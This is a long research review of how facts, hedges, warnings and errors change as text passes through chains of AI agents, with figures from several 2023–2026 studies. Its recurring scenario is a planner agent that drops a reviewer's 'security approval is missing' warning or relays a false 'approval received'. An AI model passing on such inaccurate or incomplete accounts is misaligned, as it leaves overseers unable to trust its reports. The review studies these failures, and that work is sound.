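A paraphrase can keep all of a text's facts and still change how certain it sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, using chains of five paraphrases and newer models than most earlier experiments. They asked GPT-5.4-mini which of two texts stated its main finding with more certainty, without revealing which was the original. This judgment is subjective, and people who did the same task agreed only weakly. The model matched their consensus better than the average person did.

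When Claude Haiku 4.5 passed along sentences from radiology reports, 20% of them were more certain than the original after one hop and 40% after five. If each hop had independently made 20% of the remaining sentences more certain, and none had reverted, the figure after five hops would have been 67%. Some sentences are probably more likely to change than others, as in the earlier example of sturdy and fragile items, though later hops may also have reversed some changes. With scientific findings, most of the change came at the first hop.

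In the missing-approval case, the worry was that agents would soften a firm warning. In the radiology chains, the share of sentences that became less certain stayed roughly flat, and below 15% for four of the five models. This is only partly reassuring, because the tendency to make statements more certain could turn "approval will probably follow" into "approval will follow", which can do as much harm as softening a warning.

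The usual remedies helped less with changes in certainty. In single rewrites, greedy decoding made these changes more common, mostly by making texts sound surer. A developer who lowers the temperature to protect the facts may therefore lose some of the hedges. Belem and colleagues also told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty. Together, the instructions cut the share of scientific paraphrases that changed the level of certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases roughly equal, but many individual sentences still changed.

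The rates of factual loss in GPT-3.5 and the open models of seven to nine billion parameters shouldn't be applied to current systems, which are far more capable. But a stronger model doesn't automatically prevent information loss. When paraphrasing radiology sentences once, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of them, and the much smaller Haiku 4.5 changed 29.1%. GPT-5.4-mini changed 11.1%, fewer than either the smaller or the larger version of GPT-5.4.

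### Retelling is not reporting

Rephrasing experiments can understate how much information agents lose, because rephrasing a text doesn't require leaving anything out. A planner has to choose what the next agent needs and may drop a sentence that a paraphraser would have kept. Translation experiments overstate the loss, since a team that works in English never has to send its findings through Thai. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier chains of language models did not test the transmission of task knowledge against known rules.

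Better scoring would help even without a more realistic task. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025), agents with different personas rewrite news articles along 21 branches of 30 agents each. After every rewrite, an auditing model checks whether the text still answers ten factual questions drawn from the source. These checks show the hop at which each fact went wrong and catch omissions that a check of the surviving claims would miss. They would detect the loss of the missing approval if one of the ten questions covered it. Other researchers have tracked particular kinds of content separately, as Ghafouri and Ferrara did over 100 hops. Others have told relays to preserve every fact in a task brief.

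## Which parts of a message survive retelling

Some parts of a message last for 100 hops, while others disappear after one. To find out which, Ghafouri and Ferrara passed texts through chains of 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.0 Flash, and repeated each chain 100 times. They told each agent that its text came from another AI agent and to share "the important parts" with the next. This task is closer to a planner's job than paraphrasing is. After the hundredth hop, one more agent rewrote the text for a human reader.

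### The facts that remain

The first chains started from an invented 195-word news story about the city of Riverside's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. In the story, the library director is delighted, but Robert Tran, a councilman who voted against the plan, calls the timeline unrealistic and expects the budget to grow. He points to a 2019 parks project that went 40% over budget. Ghafouri and Ferrara listed 26 elements of the story in advance and checked which remained after each hop.

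After 100 hops, the text had shrunk to about 50 words and contained an average of 8.8 elements (34%). The final rewrite for a human changed the average element count by only 0.1, as expected, since the agent had only the last message to work from.

| Kind of element | Share left after 100 hops | Half-life in hops |
|---|---|---|
| Place name | 100% | Over 100 |
| Organization, sum of money, quantities | About 50% or more | Over 100 |
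| Vote count, dates, people's names | 25% to 50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, duration | Under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Hedges and claims | Under 25% | 1 |

The categories are small because they all come from one story. "Hedges" covers two phrases and "claims" covers three. Four of those five express doubts: the timeline is unrealistic, the budget is likely to increase, and the mayor acknowledged concerns about competing priorities (counted twice, as both a hedge and a claim). The story's objections therefore belong to the group that disappeared fastest.

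But an objection can survive after losing its original wording. Ghafouri and Ferrara print one of the final texts, in which the project "faces significant risks, including a high probability of schedule delays" and budget overruns of up to 40%. This is recognizably Tran's objection, though the text no longer names Tran. It presents one opponent's opinion as a high probability, and the 40% figure from an old parks project as a forecast for the libraries. A checker that only looks for "40%" would count the fact as preserved.

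The same end text gives the project's start date as January 2024, though the original gave no year. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the loss as deletion, with little replacement. That fits the shrinking word count, but some of their other end texts contain many invented details. One chain began with a plain post by someone who was moving to Seattle for a new job and whose last day at the old one was March 15. By the end, March 15 was the start date, and the person had a "mandatory requirement" to live close to the light rail line, though the post had not mentioned a train. False alarms like this make real flags less useful.

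### Why a single retention rate doesn't fit

If every element had the same chance of surviving every hop, 34% after 100 hops would imply a per-hop retention of

$$p = 0.34^{1/100} \approx 0.989$$

At that rate, 81% of the elements, or about 21 of them, would remain after 20 hops. In fact, about two thirds had been lost by then, leaving roughly nine. Fitting the formula to the first 20 hops instead predicts too much loss later on. It gives a retention of about 0.95 per hop, which would leave a tenth of one element after 100 hops.

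A mixture of sturdy and fragile elements comes much closer. Suppose that nine elements never disappear and the other 17 have a half-life of three hops, the top of the range for the fragile kinds in the story:

| Hops | Elements left at a constant 0.989 | Elements left with 9 sturdy and 17 fragile | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.7 | 22.5 | |
| 5 | 24.6 | 14.4 | |
| 10 | 23.3 | 10.7 | |
| 20 | 20.9 | 9.2 | About 9 |
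| 100 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 8.8 |

The choice between a constant retention rate and a mixture matters for short chains, which are the ones developers build. A constant rate of 0.989 per hop, taken from the endpoint of this experiment, implies that a five-hop chain would deliver 95% of the facts, while the mixture predicts 55%.

Differences between kinds of element can't fully explain why the curve flattens, though. One of the middle kinds (the vote count, the dates or the names) had a half-life of seven hops. If every hop had kept the same share, about 0.005% of it would have been left after 100 hops, but at least a quarter was, so the curve flattens within a single kind too. Elements of the same kind may differ in how easily they are left out. The mayor, who still has to sign the measure, is probably harder to leave out than a councilman who lost the vote. Chains may also differ, because once an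 element makes it into a 50-word version, later agents have little reason to shorten the text. Ghafouri and Ferrara didn't add new elements partway through, which would have helped to separate these causes.

### Certainty drifts toward the middle

For the second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight. The least assertive versions called the link "speculative" or "merely hypothetical", and the most assertive called it a "mathematical fact". On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 hops, they all scored near 4.4, with only 0.6 points between the highest and lowest.

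One of the hedged versions mentioned "scattered observations" and suggested that people's preferences might shift elsewhere. In the final text, the observations became "recent research", and the calories people save were "typically offset" by what they eat later in the day. A bold version that had called the effect an "irrefutable fact" became a single bland sentence about what people use sweeteners for.

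Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that the model penalizes overclaiming more than excessive hedging, because the three boldest texts lost an average of 2.27 points and the two most timid gained 1.70. But the bold texts also started farther from 4.4, so they would have moved more even if the pull toward that value were equally strong on both sides.

If warnings behave the same way, "Do not send" gets weaker and "There may be a question about sign-off" gets stronger, until the human can't tell a firm finding from a passing doubt. It is very uncertain whether they do, because the boldest sweetener texts were absurd and toning them down made them more accurate. Nobody tested whether strong statements also get weaker when they are justified.

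A breakdown by Belem and colleagues reconciles this result with the radiology chains, where certainty mostly rose. When four of their five models rewrote scientific findings once, they raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences and lowered that of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Certainty can therefore move in either direction, depending on where a sentence starts, but the models raised low certainty more often than they lowered high certainty. A set of cautious sentences will become more certain on average, but a set that includes wild exaggerations may not.

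*The Broken Telephone Changes Tone*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, tracks words that signal certainty. It put 600 BBC News articles through 12 rounds of translation into another language and back, in 17 combinations of languages, models and chain designs. Hedges became rarer, while factive markers such as "know" or "realize", which present what follows as true, became more common. The drop in hedges agrees with Ghafouri and Ferrara's findings. The results can't confirm that strong claims weaken, because counts of marker words don't show what happened to those claims.

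The two studies' findings on sources differ somewhat. Evidential markers, which indicate where a claim comes from, increased in the translated news, whereas quotations disappeared quickly from the library story. The different tasks could explain this, since a translator has no reason to cut an attribution to save space. Translation did remove some information about who did what. Passive sentences that name the actor in a "by" phrase declined especially fast, so "rejected by the security team" could plausibly become "rejected", and the person who has to fix the problem wouldn't know whom to ask.

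Current models can preserve hedges when asked to reproduce everything. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, put difficult sentences through one round trip of translation in seven languages, including Fijian and Kinyarwanda. Numbers, dates and modal force (the difference between "must" and "may") came back almost intact. Although one round trip is a weaker test than 12, the result suggests that an agent told to share the important parts drops a hedge mainly because it judges it unimportant.

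### Arguments reduced to their names

A concern often arrives as one view among several, and Ghafouri and Ferrara tested how well such a text survives retelling. Their third source described three views on how organizations should handle personal data, one stressing the benefits of wide access, one the risk of misuse, and one the effect on public trust. After 100 hops, the texts retained an average of 0.91 of a possible three views. Explicit mention that the choice involves trade-offs survived more often, in 59% of the end texts. Many readers would therefore learn that there are competing considerations without learning what they are.

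The format also changed, from views attributed to people ("some observers suggest") in the source toward numbered lists and abstract frameworks in the end texts. On a five-point scale from views that people hold to a purely analytical framework, the average rose from 1.33 to 3.29. The texts remained fairly neutral about which view was right. The change could still do harm when the message is a concern, because readers may not see that an answer is needed if "the reviewer found no approval" becomes "balance speed against security."

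For the fourth experiment, which set arguments against one another, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote four arguments about zoning for apartment buildings and four about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Two in each set were "strong" and two were "weak". These labels follow the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, who call an argument strong if it comes readily to mind and seems relevant to ordinary people, so a weak argument can still be valid. The weak arguments against the two proposals were about proper democratic procedure and the university's reputation.

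Each argument had a list of eight characteristic words and phrases, and its score was the share of them still in the text. When all four arguments traveled together, the strong ones ended at 0.25 and the weak ones at 0.14. Arguments for and against the proposals did about equally well. When each argument traveled alone, the gap between strong and weak mostly vanished:

| Argument | Score alone | Score alongside the other three |
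|---|---|---|
| Environmental benefit (weak) | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| University's reputation (weak) | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Free speech (strong) | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Physical safety (strong) | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that competition filters out less persuasive arguments, but for the speaker debate, at least, much of the apparent advantage of strong arguments could come from the word lists used for scoring. In the final text that they print, the debate is reduced to a "four-pillar framework" of free expression, educational value, physical safety and institutional reputation, with no reasons given for any of them. Yet free speech scores two out of eight because its list contains both "free expression" and "expression", and physical safety scores two for the same reason. The other two arguments score one each. The resulting scores, 0.25 and 0.125, are very close to the averages in the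 experiment.

On either reading, much less of the weak arguments survived when they appeared with other arguments. The reputation argument kept about three of its eight phrases when it appeared alone and about one when it appeared with the others. How much of a concern survives thus depends on what else is in the message. If a researcher tests whether a planner passes on a missing approval when that is the only problem in the file, the result may greatly overstate how often the planner would do so in a file with five problems. A missing approval is also a procedural matter, like the democratic-process argument that Ghafouri and Ferrara classed as weak.

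### Muted emotion and contented readers

The fifth set of experiments suggests that writing the warning in capital letters wouldn't help a reviewer get attention for long. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, from a flat announcement to a breathless one with "I'M SHAKING" in it. On a seven-point scale of emotional intensity, the most intense post fell from 6.75 to 3.65. The second most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50, below the final score of a post that started out only mildly emotional. The final texts tend to report feelings in the third person, for example that "the user" has "significant anxiety regarding the transition".

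In another test, each post had one dominant emotion, and a judging model picked the emotion that best fitted the end text. It recognized anxiety in 96% of chains, anger in 94% and joy in 89%, but hope in only 32% and disgust in 4%. The disgusted post accused the old employer of corruption, and the judge classed 61% of its end texts as hopeful. The judge had to choose one of the five emotions, with no neutral option, so it may have classed a dry sentence about starting a new job as hopeful. The results don't show whether the accusation itself survived, which would be worth checking because an agent might need to pass on an accusation of wrongdoing.

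Anxiety remained recognizable through 100 hops between agents, but recognition fell from 96% to 27% in the final rewrite for a human. For anger, it fell from 94% to 59%. Most of the anxious posts turned hopeful. The judge also rated the rewritten posts as positive on average, at 5.1 on a scale where 4 is neutral, so the missing neutral option doesn't explain this shift. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that models trained to be helpful treat helpfulness as being encouraging when they write for people. In the library chains, the same final step left the facts almost unchanged. Counting facts at the human end of a chain would therefore not reveal the change in tone.

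Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each of five surveys and gave them either an original text or an end text. For the library story, readers of the original answered 81% of factual questions correctly, and readers of the end text answered 42%. Most readers of the end text knew the cost of the project (78%) and the level of public support (88%), but almost none knew how many jobs it would create (2%) or who had objected to the timeline (1%). Guessing among the three people listed would have produced far more correct answers to the last question. The mayor, who was about to sign the measure, was the only person still named in the end text, so readers probably picked her.

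These figures describe only one end text, because everyone in that group read the same one. That text happened to keep the level of support, even though percentages were among the elements least likely to survive across the 100 chains. Its readers noticed that something was missing and rated the information as less sufficient than readers of the original did.

Readers did, however, find the sweetener texts more credible after 100 hops, by 0.64 points out of seven for the hedged version and 0.90 for the bold one. This was the only survey that asked about credibility, and both originals were deliberately extreme. Almost any sober rewrite might have seemed more credible than "undeniably superior" or "perhaps theoretically possible". The result is therefore weak evidence that relaying makes text sound more authoritative while removing its substance, though it has attracted attention as a sign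 of this. In the other surveys, people judged the relayed texts to be less informative, less fair to both sides or less genuine. A person at the end of a chain may well sense that a message lacks substance, but can't tell from that what was lost.

### Are warnings a special case?

None of these texts contained an instruction to stop, but there is some evidence that warnings last longer than other content. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) reran five experiments on human memory and retelling with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. One text was a consumer report about a running shoe, for a friend who was thinking of buying a pair. Some statements described a danger (the straps can cause sprained ankles in other sports), some were merely negative (the fabric may smell if not cleaned properly), and the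 rest were neutral. The model shortened the report three times in a row in each of five chains.

The model kept the threat-related statements and dropped most of the others. In a statistical analysis, its retention rate was about 52 percentage points higher for threat-related statements than for other statements, but only 7 points higher for negative statements than for neutral ones. As in other chains, most of the change happened in the first retelling. The model also made some ambiguous events more threatening. In another story, a character saw a man taking an old woman's bag, which could have been help or theft, and most of the retellings presented it as theft.

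This result may be compatible with the muting that Ghafouri and Ferrara found, because the two experiments measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield recorded whether a statement was still there, so a sentence about sprained ankles counts even if the model words it flatly. A chain could easily keep the mention of a danger while losing the alarmed tone. The end text of the library story fits this pattern. It omits the director's praise and the 35 new jobs, but one of its three paragraphs is about risks. This is little more than a hypothesis, since the library story is a single text and the ChatGPT chains used a model that is now very old.

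The purpose of a message may also affect which parts survive. A friend who is about to buy the shoes needs to know about the ankles. Ghafouri and Ferrara's agents did not know what the next reader would do with the information. A planner whose instructions mention only a deadline does have a purpose, but it directs the planner's attention to the deadline rather than the warning.

Results from experiments with people are similarly mixed. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read six articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, then discussed it with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The chance of losing a piece of information was high at the first two positions and then settled at about 0.2 per person, a half-life of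 about three hops. This chance didn't differ significantly between kinds of information, such as side effects and personal anecdotes. The losses also didn't taper off as they did with Gemini, perhaps because people have to speak from memory, while a model has the whole text in front of it.

Negative sentences about triclosan survived retelling better than positive ones, but most of both were lost. Moussaïd and colleagues fitted curves in which the number of positive sentences at position $x$ in the chain is proportional to $x^{-0.96}$, and the number of negative sentences to $x^{-0.62}$. On these curves, 11% of the positive sentences and 24% of the negative ones remain at the tenth person. If a conversation started with equal numbers of both, about 69% of those remaining would then be negative.

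For agents, the cause of the bias matters more than its direction. People who thought triclosan was dangerous tended to filter out the reassuring parts, and those who were less worried tended to do the reverse. Listeners also moved a little under halfway toward the view they heard. In simulations with these two effects, a message gradually came to match the group's prior opinion, even when it started on the other side. In the actual chains, warnings made up a growing share of a shrinking message, probably because most participants leaned toward worry to begin with. In a group that expects things to be fine, the same process would gradually weaken a warning.

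People sometimes favor reassuring news over bad news. In the online network experiment in *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, participants could send each other danger signals or safe signals. Safe signals were more likely to set off a chain of responses, whether or not a disaster was coming. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but the warnings spread further in later rounds.

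These results are not very encouraging for the missing approval. The threats that ChatGPT preserved so well were physical injuries, which are easy to recognize as important. "Security approval is not on file" describes no injury and isn't worded alarmingly. It is probably closer to the fabric that may smell, which had a 7-point advantage over neutral information. A reviewer could improve its chances of surviving by stating the consequence in the same sentence, for instance that sending the document now would breach company policy. That would give the next agent a reason to treat the line as important, though the experiments here didn't test this.

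## Relays told to copy everything faithfully

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026), an independent researcher, sent short work briefs through chains of six hops. Every agent was told to reissue the complete handoff, rather than share "the important parts", which would have let it leave things out. With a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3% of the facts were still correct at the end. With a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, small enough to run on a home computer, the figure was between 61.2% and 81.7%, depending on the message format.

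### Twelve known facts

Each brief was about software migration, incident response or logistics, and contained twelve invented facts that a program had inserted into a template. A software brief, for instance, named a ticket's owner and reviewer, gave a budget and a deadline, and prohibited a schema rollback (undoing changes to a database's structure).

Because a program generated the facts, Zeng had an exact list of what each message should contain and didn't need a model to interpret the original. Zeng also checked all twelve facts after every hop, so the scores reflect omissions, which the factuality score in the translation chains missed. The facts are invented, so a grader can't fill gaps from general knowledge.

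The first agent rewrote the brief in one of five formats. Each later agent saw only the previous message and kept to the same format:

| Format | What the agent had to write |
|---|---|
| Free prose | Ordinary text, with no further rules |
| Precise prose | Ordinary text that conveys every fact and keeps names, numbers and codes word for word |
| JSON | A common data format, here with six fixed headings such as "people" and "prohibitions" |
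| Triples | Lines made up of a subject, a relation and an object |
| Key-value lines | Lines that pair a label with a value, with no fixed set of labels |

After each hop, DeepSeek read only that hop's message and answered twelve questions about it, and a program compared the answers with the original facts. Recall is the share of correct answers. DeepSeek also answered the questions for the Qwen chains, so their lower scores don't come from a weaker reader. In the other chains, DeepSeek was reading its own messages, which is a slight weakness in the method, but Zeng also counted how many facts still appeared in their original wording. That count doesn't use a model and shows much the same pattern.

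### Almost no loss with a strong model

With DeepSeek and precise prose, recall after six hops was 1.000 on 100 briefs. The perfect score is more informative than it may seem, because Zeng reports one average for all twelve facts. Key-value lines had the lowest recall, 0.973, which amounts to about a third of a fact missing per brief. If every missing fact were a prohibition, nearly a third of the briefs could have lost one, and the average would still look excellent. A recall of 1.000 leaves no room for that. (For any single fact, 100 chains without a loss are still compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 3% over the six hops.)

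Key-value lines lost 2.7 points at the first hop and nothing measurable afterwards. Some of that loss may come from the grader misreading the format, since Zeng never tested the grader on the original briefs. Free prose was the only format that kept getting worse, losing just 0.4 points between the first hop and the sixth. A partial rerun with another strong model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, showed the same pattern in the exact-wording count.

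Real agents usually do other work besides passing on messages. To imitate this, Zeng had DeepSeek first explain which item in the handoff was most time-critical, then deleted the explanation before forwarding the message. On 60 briefs, the agents wrote 24% to 53% more, but average recall changed by at most 0.4 points in any format. The statistics rule out an effect larger than about 1.8 points. However, this distraction is mild because the question directs the agent's attention to the brief and gives it no reason to cut anything, while a planner with a deadline has to think about something else. Zeng didn't try the extra task with Qwen, where far more information could have been lost.

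### Format matters when the model is weak

Qwen chains that used JSON lost many facts at the first hop but few afterward. Recall after the first hop was 0.800 for JSON, against 0.962 for precise prose, because turning prose into a rigid structure is hard for a small model. Over the next five hops, JSON lost another 4.7 points, while free prose lost 21.8.

Recall can be converted to per-hop retention. For precise prose, the format with the highest recall at the end, the average over hops two to six is

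$$\left(\frac{0.817}{0.962}\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.968$$

The same calculation for the other formats gives:

| Format (Qwen) | Kept at the first hop | Kept per hop after that | Left after six hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise prose | 96.2% | 96.8% | 81.7% |
| JSON | 80.0% | 98.8% | 75.3% |
| Free prose (exact wording) | 87.3% | 95.9% | 70.7% |
| Key-value lines | 76.5% | 96.0% | 62.3% |
| Triples | 81.9% | 94.3% | 61.2% |

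The free-prose row uses the exact-wording count, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

A constant rate of loss per hop describes precise prose quite well but is badly wrong for JSON. With JSON, 80% of the facts were left after one hop, so a constant rate would leave 26% after six hops. The actual figure was 75%. Most of the loss came in the first hop, because only the first agent had to convert prose into a new structure.

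If these rates continued, JSON would overtake precise prose at around the tenth hop, though nobody has run the chains that far. Zeng also suggests having a strong model write the JSON once and letting weak models relay it. Multiplying DeepSeek's JSON recall by Qwen's later retention gives an estimated recall of about 94% after six hops. This estimate is probably too high, because the facts that survived Qwen's first attempt may have been easier to keep.

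It is less clear why JSON preserves facts. Zeng's explanation is that fixed headings give each fact a stable place, which fits the larger losses with key-value lines later in the chain. Another reason may be that models are trained on a lot of JSON. The question hardly matters for a strong model like DeepSeek, whose precise prose was as accurate as its JSON and 26% shorter.

In three of the formats, Qwen's recall was 3 to 5 points lower than the exact-wording count. Zeng takes this as a sign that the messages kept the words of some facts without the connections between them, as when a name remains without its role.

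### A wrong name survives too

Zeng also tested whether a relay that preserves true facts preserves false ones. After the third hop of each Qwen chain, a program replaced the owner's name with another plausible one, for instance changing Felix Okafor to Hassan Petrov. The altered message and an unaltered copy then each went through three more hops. The program could make the replacement in 164 of 200 chains, because the name had already disappeared from the other 36.

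The wrong name survived to the end of 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. In the unaltered copies, the right name survived in 86% to 100%. The model passed on true and false names about equally well, and even the lowest figure, 83%, is a retention of about 0.94 per hop.

An orchestrator told to copy everything will most likely pass on a false reassurance as well as a real warning. If a planner misreads the file in the missing-approval case and writes "Security approval received," the human will probably read that clear, specific and false statement. DeepSeek would presumably preserve it even more reliably than Qwen, though Zeng ran this test only on Qwen.

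No agent could have corrected the name, since nothing else in the brief indicated who the owner was. A false reassurance may be easier to catch if the reviewer's objection is still in the message and contradicts it. Zeng didn't test such errors, so it is unknown whether agents would notice the conflict or just copy both statements.

The other eleven facts suffered no detectable damage. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how small errors grow into a false consensus, and this result is mildly reassuring about that danger. But the test can't rule out a loss of up to 13 points in free prose, and little in the brief depended on the owner's name. More depends on an approval, because once the planner treats it as granted, every later step in the plan may rely on it.

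### Errors in chains that do more than copy

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested a four-agent pipeline for financial analysis, in which later steps depend on the figures from the first. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst uses them to compute growth rates and ratios, a writer turns the analysis into a report, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Only the researcher sees the filings. Singh and Pawar inserted 346 wrong figures after the first step, and 60.7% of them were still in the final report.

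That is lower than in Zeng's chains, but the agents didn't necessarily catch the other 40%. Most of the wrong figures that disappeared were lost when the writer turned the analysis into prose, a step that probably removes correct figures too. A wrong figure can also disappear after the analyst has used it to calculate a growth rate, which nobody can then trace. Likewise, a later message might omit "Security approval received" but keep the plan to send the document.

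Singh and Pawar then added automatic checks that compared the figures with the source. With a check at every handoff, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end. They conclude that timing matters more than method, but the comparison was uneven because the final check could only detect errors, with no later agent to correct them. The earlier checks also needed access to the correct figures. In the approval case, that would mean opening the approval record at each handoff.

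Even then, some corrections got lost. The checks caught 266 wrong figures and gave the next agent the correct ones, but in 87 cases the agent removed the wrong figure without passing on the correct one.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, seem to find that errors decrease along a chain instead of building up. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents that answered questions on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims, where 0 is best, fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. From one agent to the next, agents corrected 35.2% of the tracked claims, left errors unchanged in 21.3% and made errors worse in 7.3%. They deleted 11.4%, which lowers the error score but can also remove useful content.

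Part of this improvement comes from the choice of models. GPT-5.3's average score matches the first-agent average to six decimal places, and Llama 3 70B's matches the third-agent average. GPT-5.3 apparently always went first in the main experiment and Llama always third, so the drop could just mean that Llama scores better. A separate comparison of different orders suggests that position also matters. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, better than its average of 0.418 as the first agent.

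The more important difference from Zeng's test is that Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original question and all the earlier answers. The topics are also ones that any large model knows well.

| Experiment | What later agents could check against | What became of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng | Nothing | 83% to 100% remained after three hops |
| Singh and Pawar, no checks | Nothing beyond internal consistency | 60.7% remained in the final report |
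| Singh and Pawar, checks at each handoff | The correct figures | 16.2% remained in the final report |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The question, earlier answers and general knowledge | At each step, 35.2% of tracked claims corrected and 21.3% preserved as errors |

The rows measure somewhat different things, but agents clearly correct more errors when they have something to check against. An agent can check a claim about photosynthesis against what it learned in training. It can't do that for the name of a fictional ticket's owner, or for whether a particular company approved a particular document, so a false statement about the approval will stand until somebody checks the file.

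### Does a collapse need a weak model or a change to the text?

Zeng concludes that relaying text causes large losses only when the model is weak or the task has agents transform the content. The collapse in Ao and colleagues' five-agent relay fits this conclusion, because its first agent had to analyze the question instead of passing it on. Switching to o4-mini, a reasoning model, didn't help, and accuracy still fell from 89.9% for a single agent to 37.0% for a relay of three.

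Better evidence comes from much stronger models. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit real documents from 52 professional fields. Each edit had a reverse that undid it, so a perfect model would end up with the original document. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them again. Every step started in a fresh session, so the steps form a kind of transmission chain.

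After 20 steps, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 73.1% and GPT-5.4 kept 71.5%. Newer models would probably do better, since a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, released 16 months before GPT-5.4, kept only 14.7%. Still, these were among the strongest models available in spring 2026, and transforming the text was enough to cause serious losses.

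An average loss of 25% over 20 steps is equivalent to retaining 98.6% at each step, but hardly any document degraded that evenly. About 80% of the loss came from occasional drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip. Within 20 steps, 38% of Gemini runs and 55% of GPT-5.4 runs had such a drop. A developer who tests a chain a few times could easily miss the problem.

The results also suggest that length is a third condition, which Zeng's account leaves out. After 20 steps, GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9% of those with 10,000. Zeng's precise-prose messages averaged 143 tokens. Laban and colleagues didn't test models on merely copying the long documents, so it's hard to say how much of the damage comes from length and how much from the edits.

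Exact copying isn't entirely solved either. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Copying Is Hard* that open models of four to eight billion parameters often made mistakes when reproducing passages from contracts, scientific papers or code. Their test is stricter than Zeng's, since one wrong character counts as a failure. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that leading models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, stopped early or returned nothing. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests that training models to be helpful and concise may push them toward summarizing long data when they should reproduce it. These failures pose little threat to a one-line warning, but they might to a long report with a warning somewhere in the middle.

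Zeng's chains also made the facts unusually easy to preserve. Each brief was a dense list of clear, equally relevant items in template English, without doubts, opinions or objections. Every agent had instructions to pass on every item, and similar wording slowed the loss in the GPT-3.5 chains of *The PIMMUR Principles*. No agent had anything to gain by leaving an item out. The prohibitions were the closest thing to a concern, but they were part of the assignment rather than objections that interrupted it. The strong-model results also come mainly from one model and one author's work.

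Within those limits, the test is good evidence that a capable model can carry "Do not send, security approval is missing" through six hops. If a planner built on such a model drops the line, the likely cause is its instructions for handling the report. A length limit alone may cause the omission. In the chains of *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, each agent can leave its successor only 300 characters, so it cannot copy everything.

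## Repeated summaries of unfinished work

The agents in Zeng's relays copied briefs that already stated every fact. An agent that hands over a job partway through hasn't worked everything out yet. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested this situation with small text games whose rules the agents had to discover. After eight games, a chain of agents that passed on short notes had typically learned about as much as a single agent with a full memory had learned after four.

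### A game with hidden rules

Liu built 56 games, or "worlds". In one of them, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials by being off, dim, bright or blinking. One button starts a timed operation. The other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one move in between. If the agent makes three moves without completing the operation, everything stops. Four completions win the game.

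None of this is explained on the screen, and the agent doesn't know the goal. It gets one attempt, called a life, and its score is the highest of five marks it reaches. The rules stay the same, but every life starts from a different layout, so the winning moves from one life almost never work in the next.

For each world there is also a designer's note that gives all the rules in at most 300 characters. With this note, a DeepSeek model won 95.8% of its lives, and without it 0.6%. The rules therefore fit in the space, and an agent that knows them can play. Liu compared six conditions:

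| Condition | What the agent receives before a life | What the writer of the next note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | (no note) |
| Relay | The previous agent's 300-character note | That note and its own life |
| Compaction relay | The previous agent's 300-character note | That note and the record of every life so far |
| Record relay | The full record of all earlier lives | (no note) |
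| Memory | Everything, since one agent plays all eight lives | (no note) |
| Oracle | The designer's note | (no note) |

The records contain the screens and the actions but leave out the agents' reasoning.

### How much the chains failed to pass on

All six models did worse in the relay than with a full memory. The scores below are averages over lives five to eight, and the last column is the share of the improvement over Solo that the relay missed.

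| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% |

For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain scored about the same as the single agent did in its fourth life. For the other two, its score was closer to the single agent's in its third life. The chains learned more slowly than the single agent, but they were still improving at the end.

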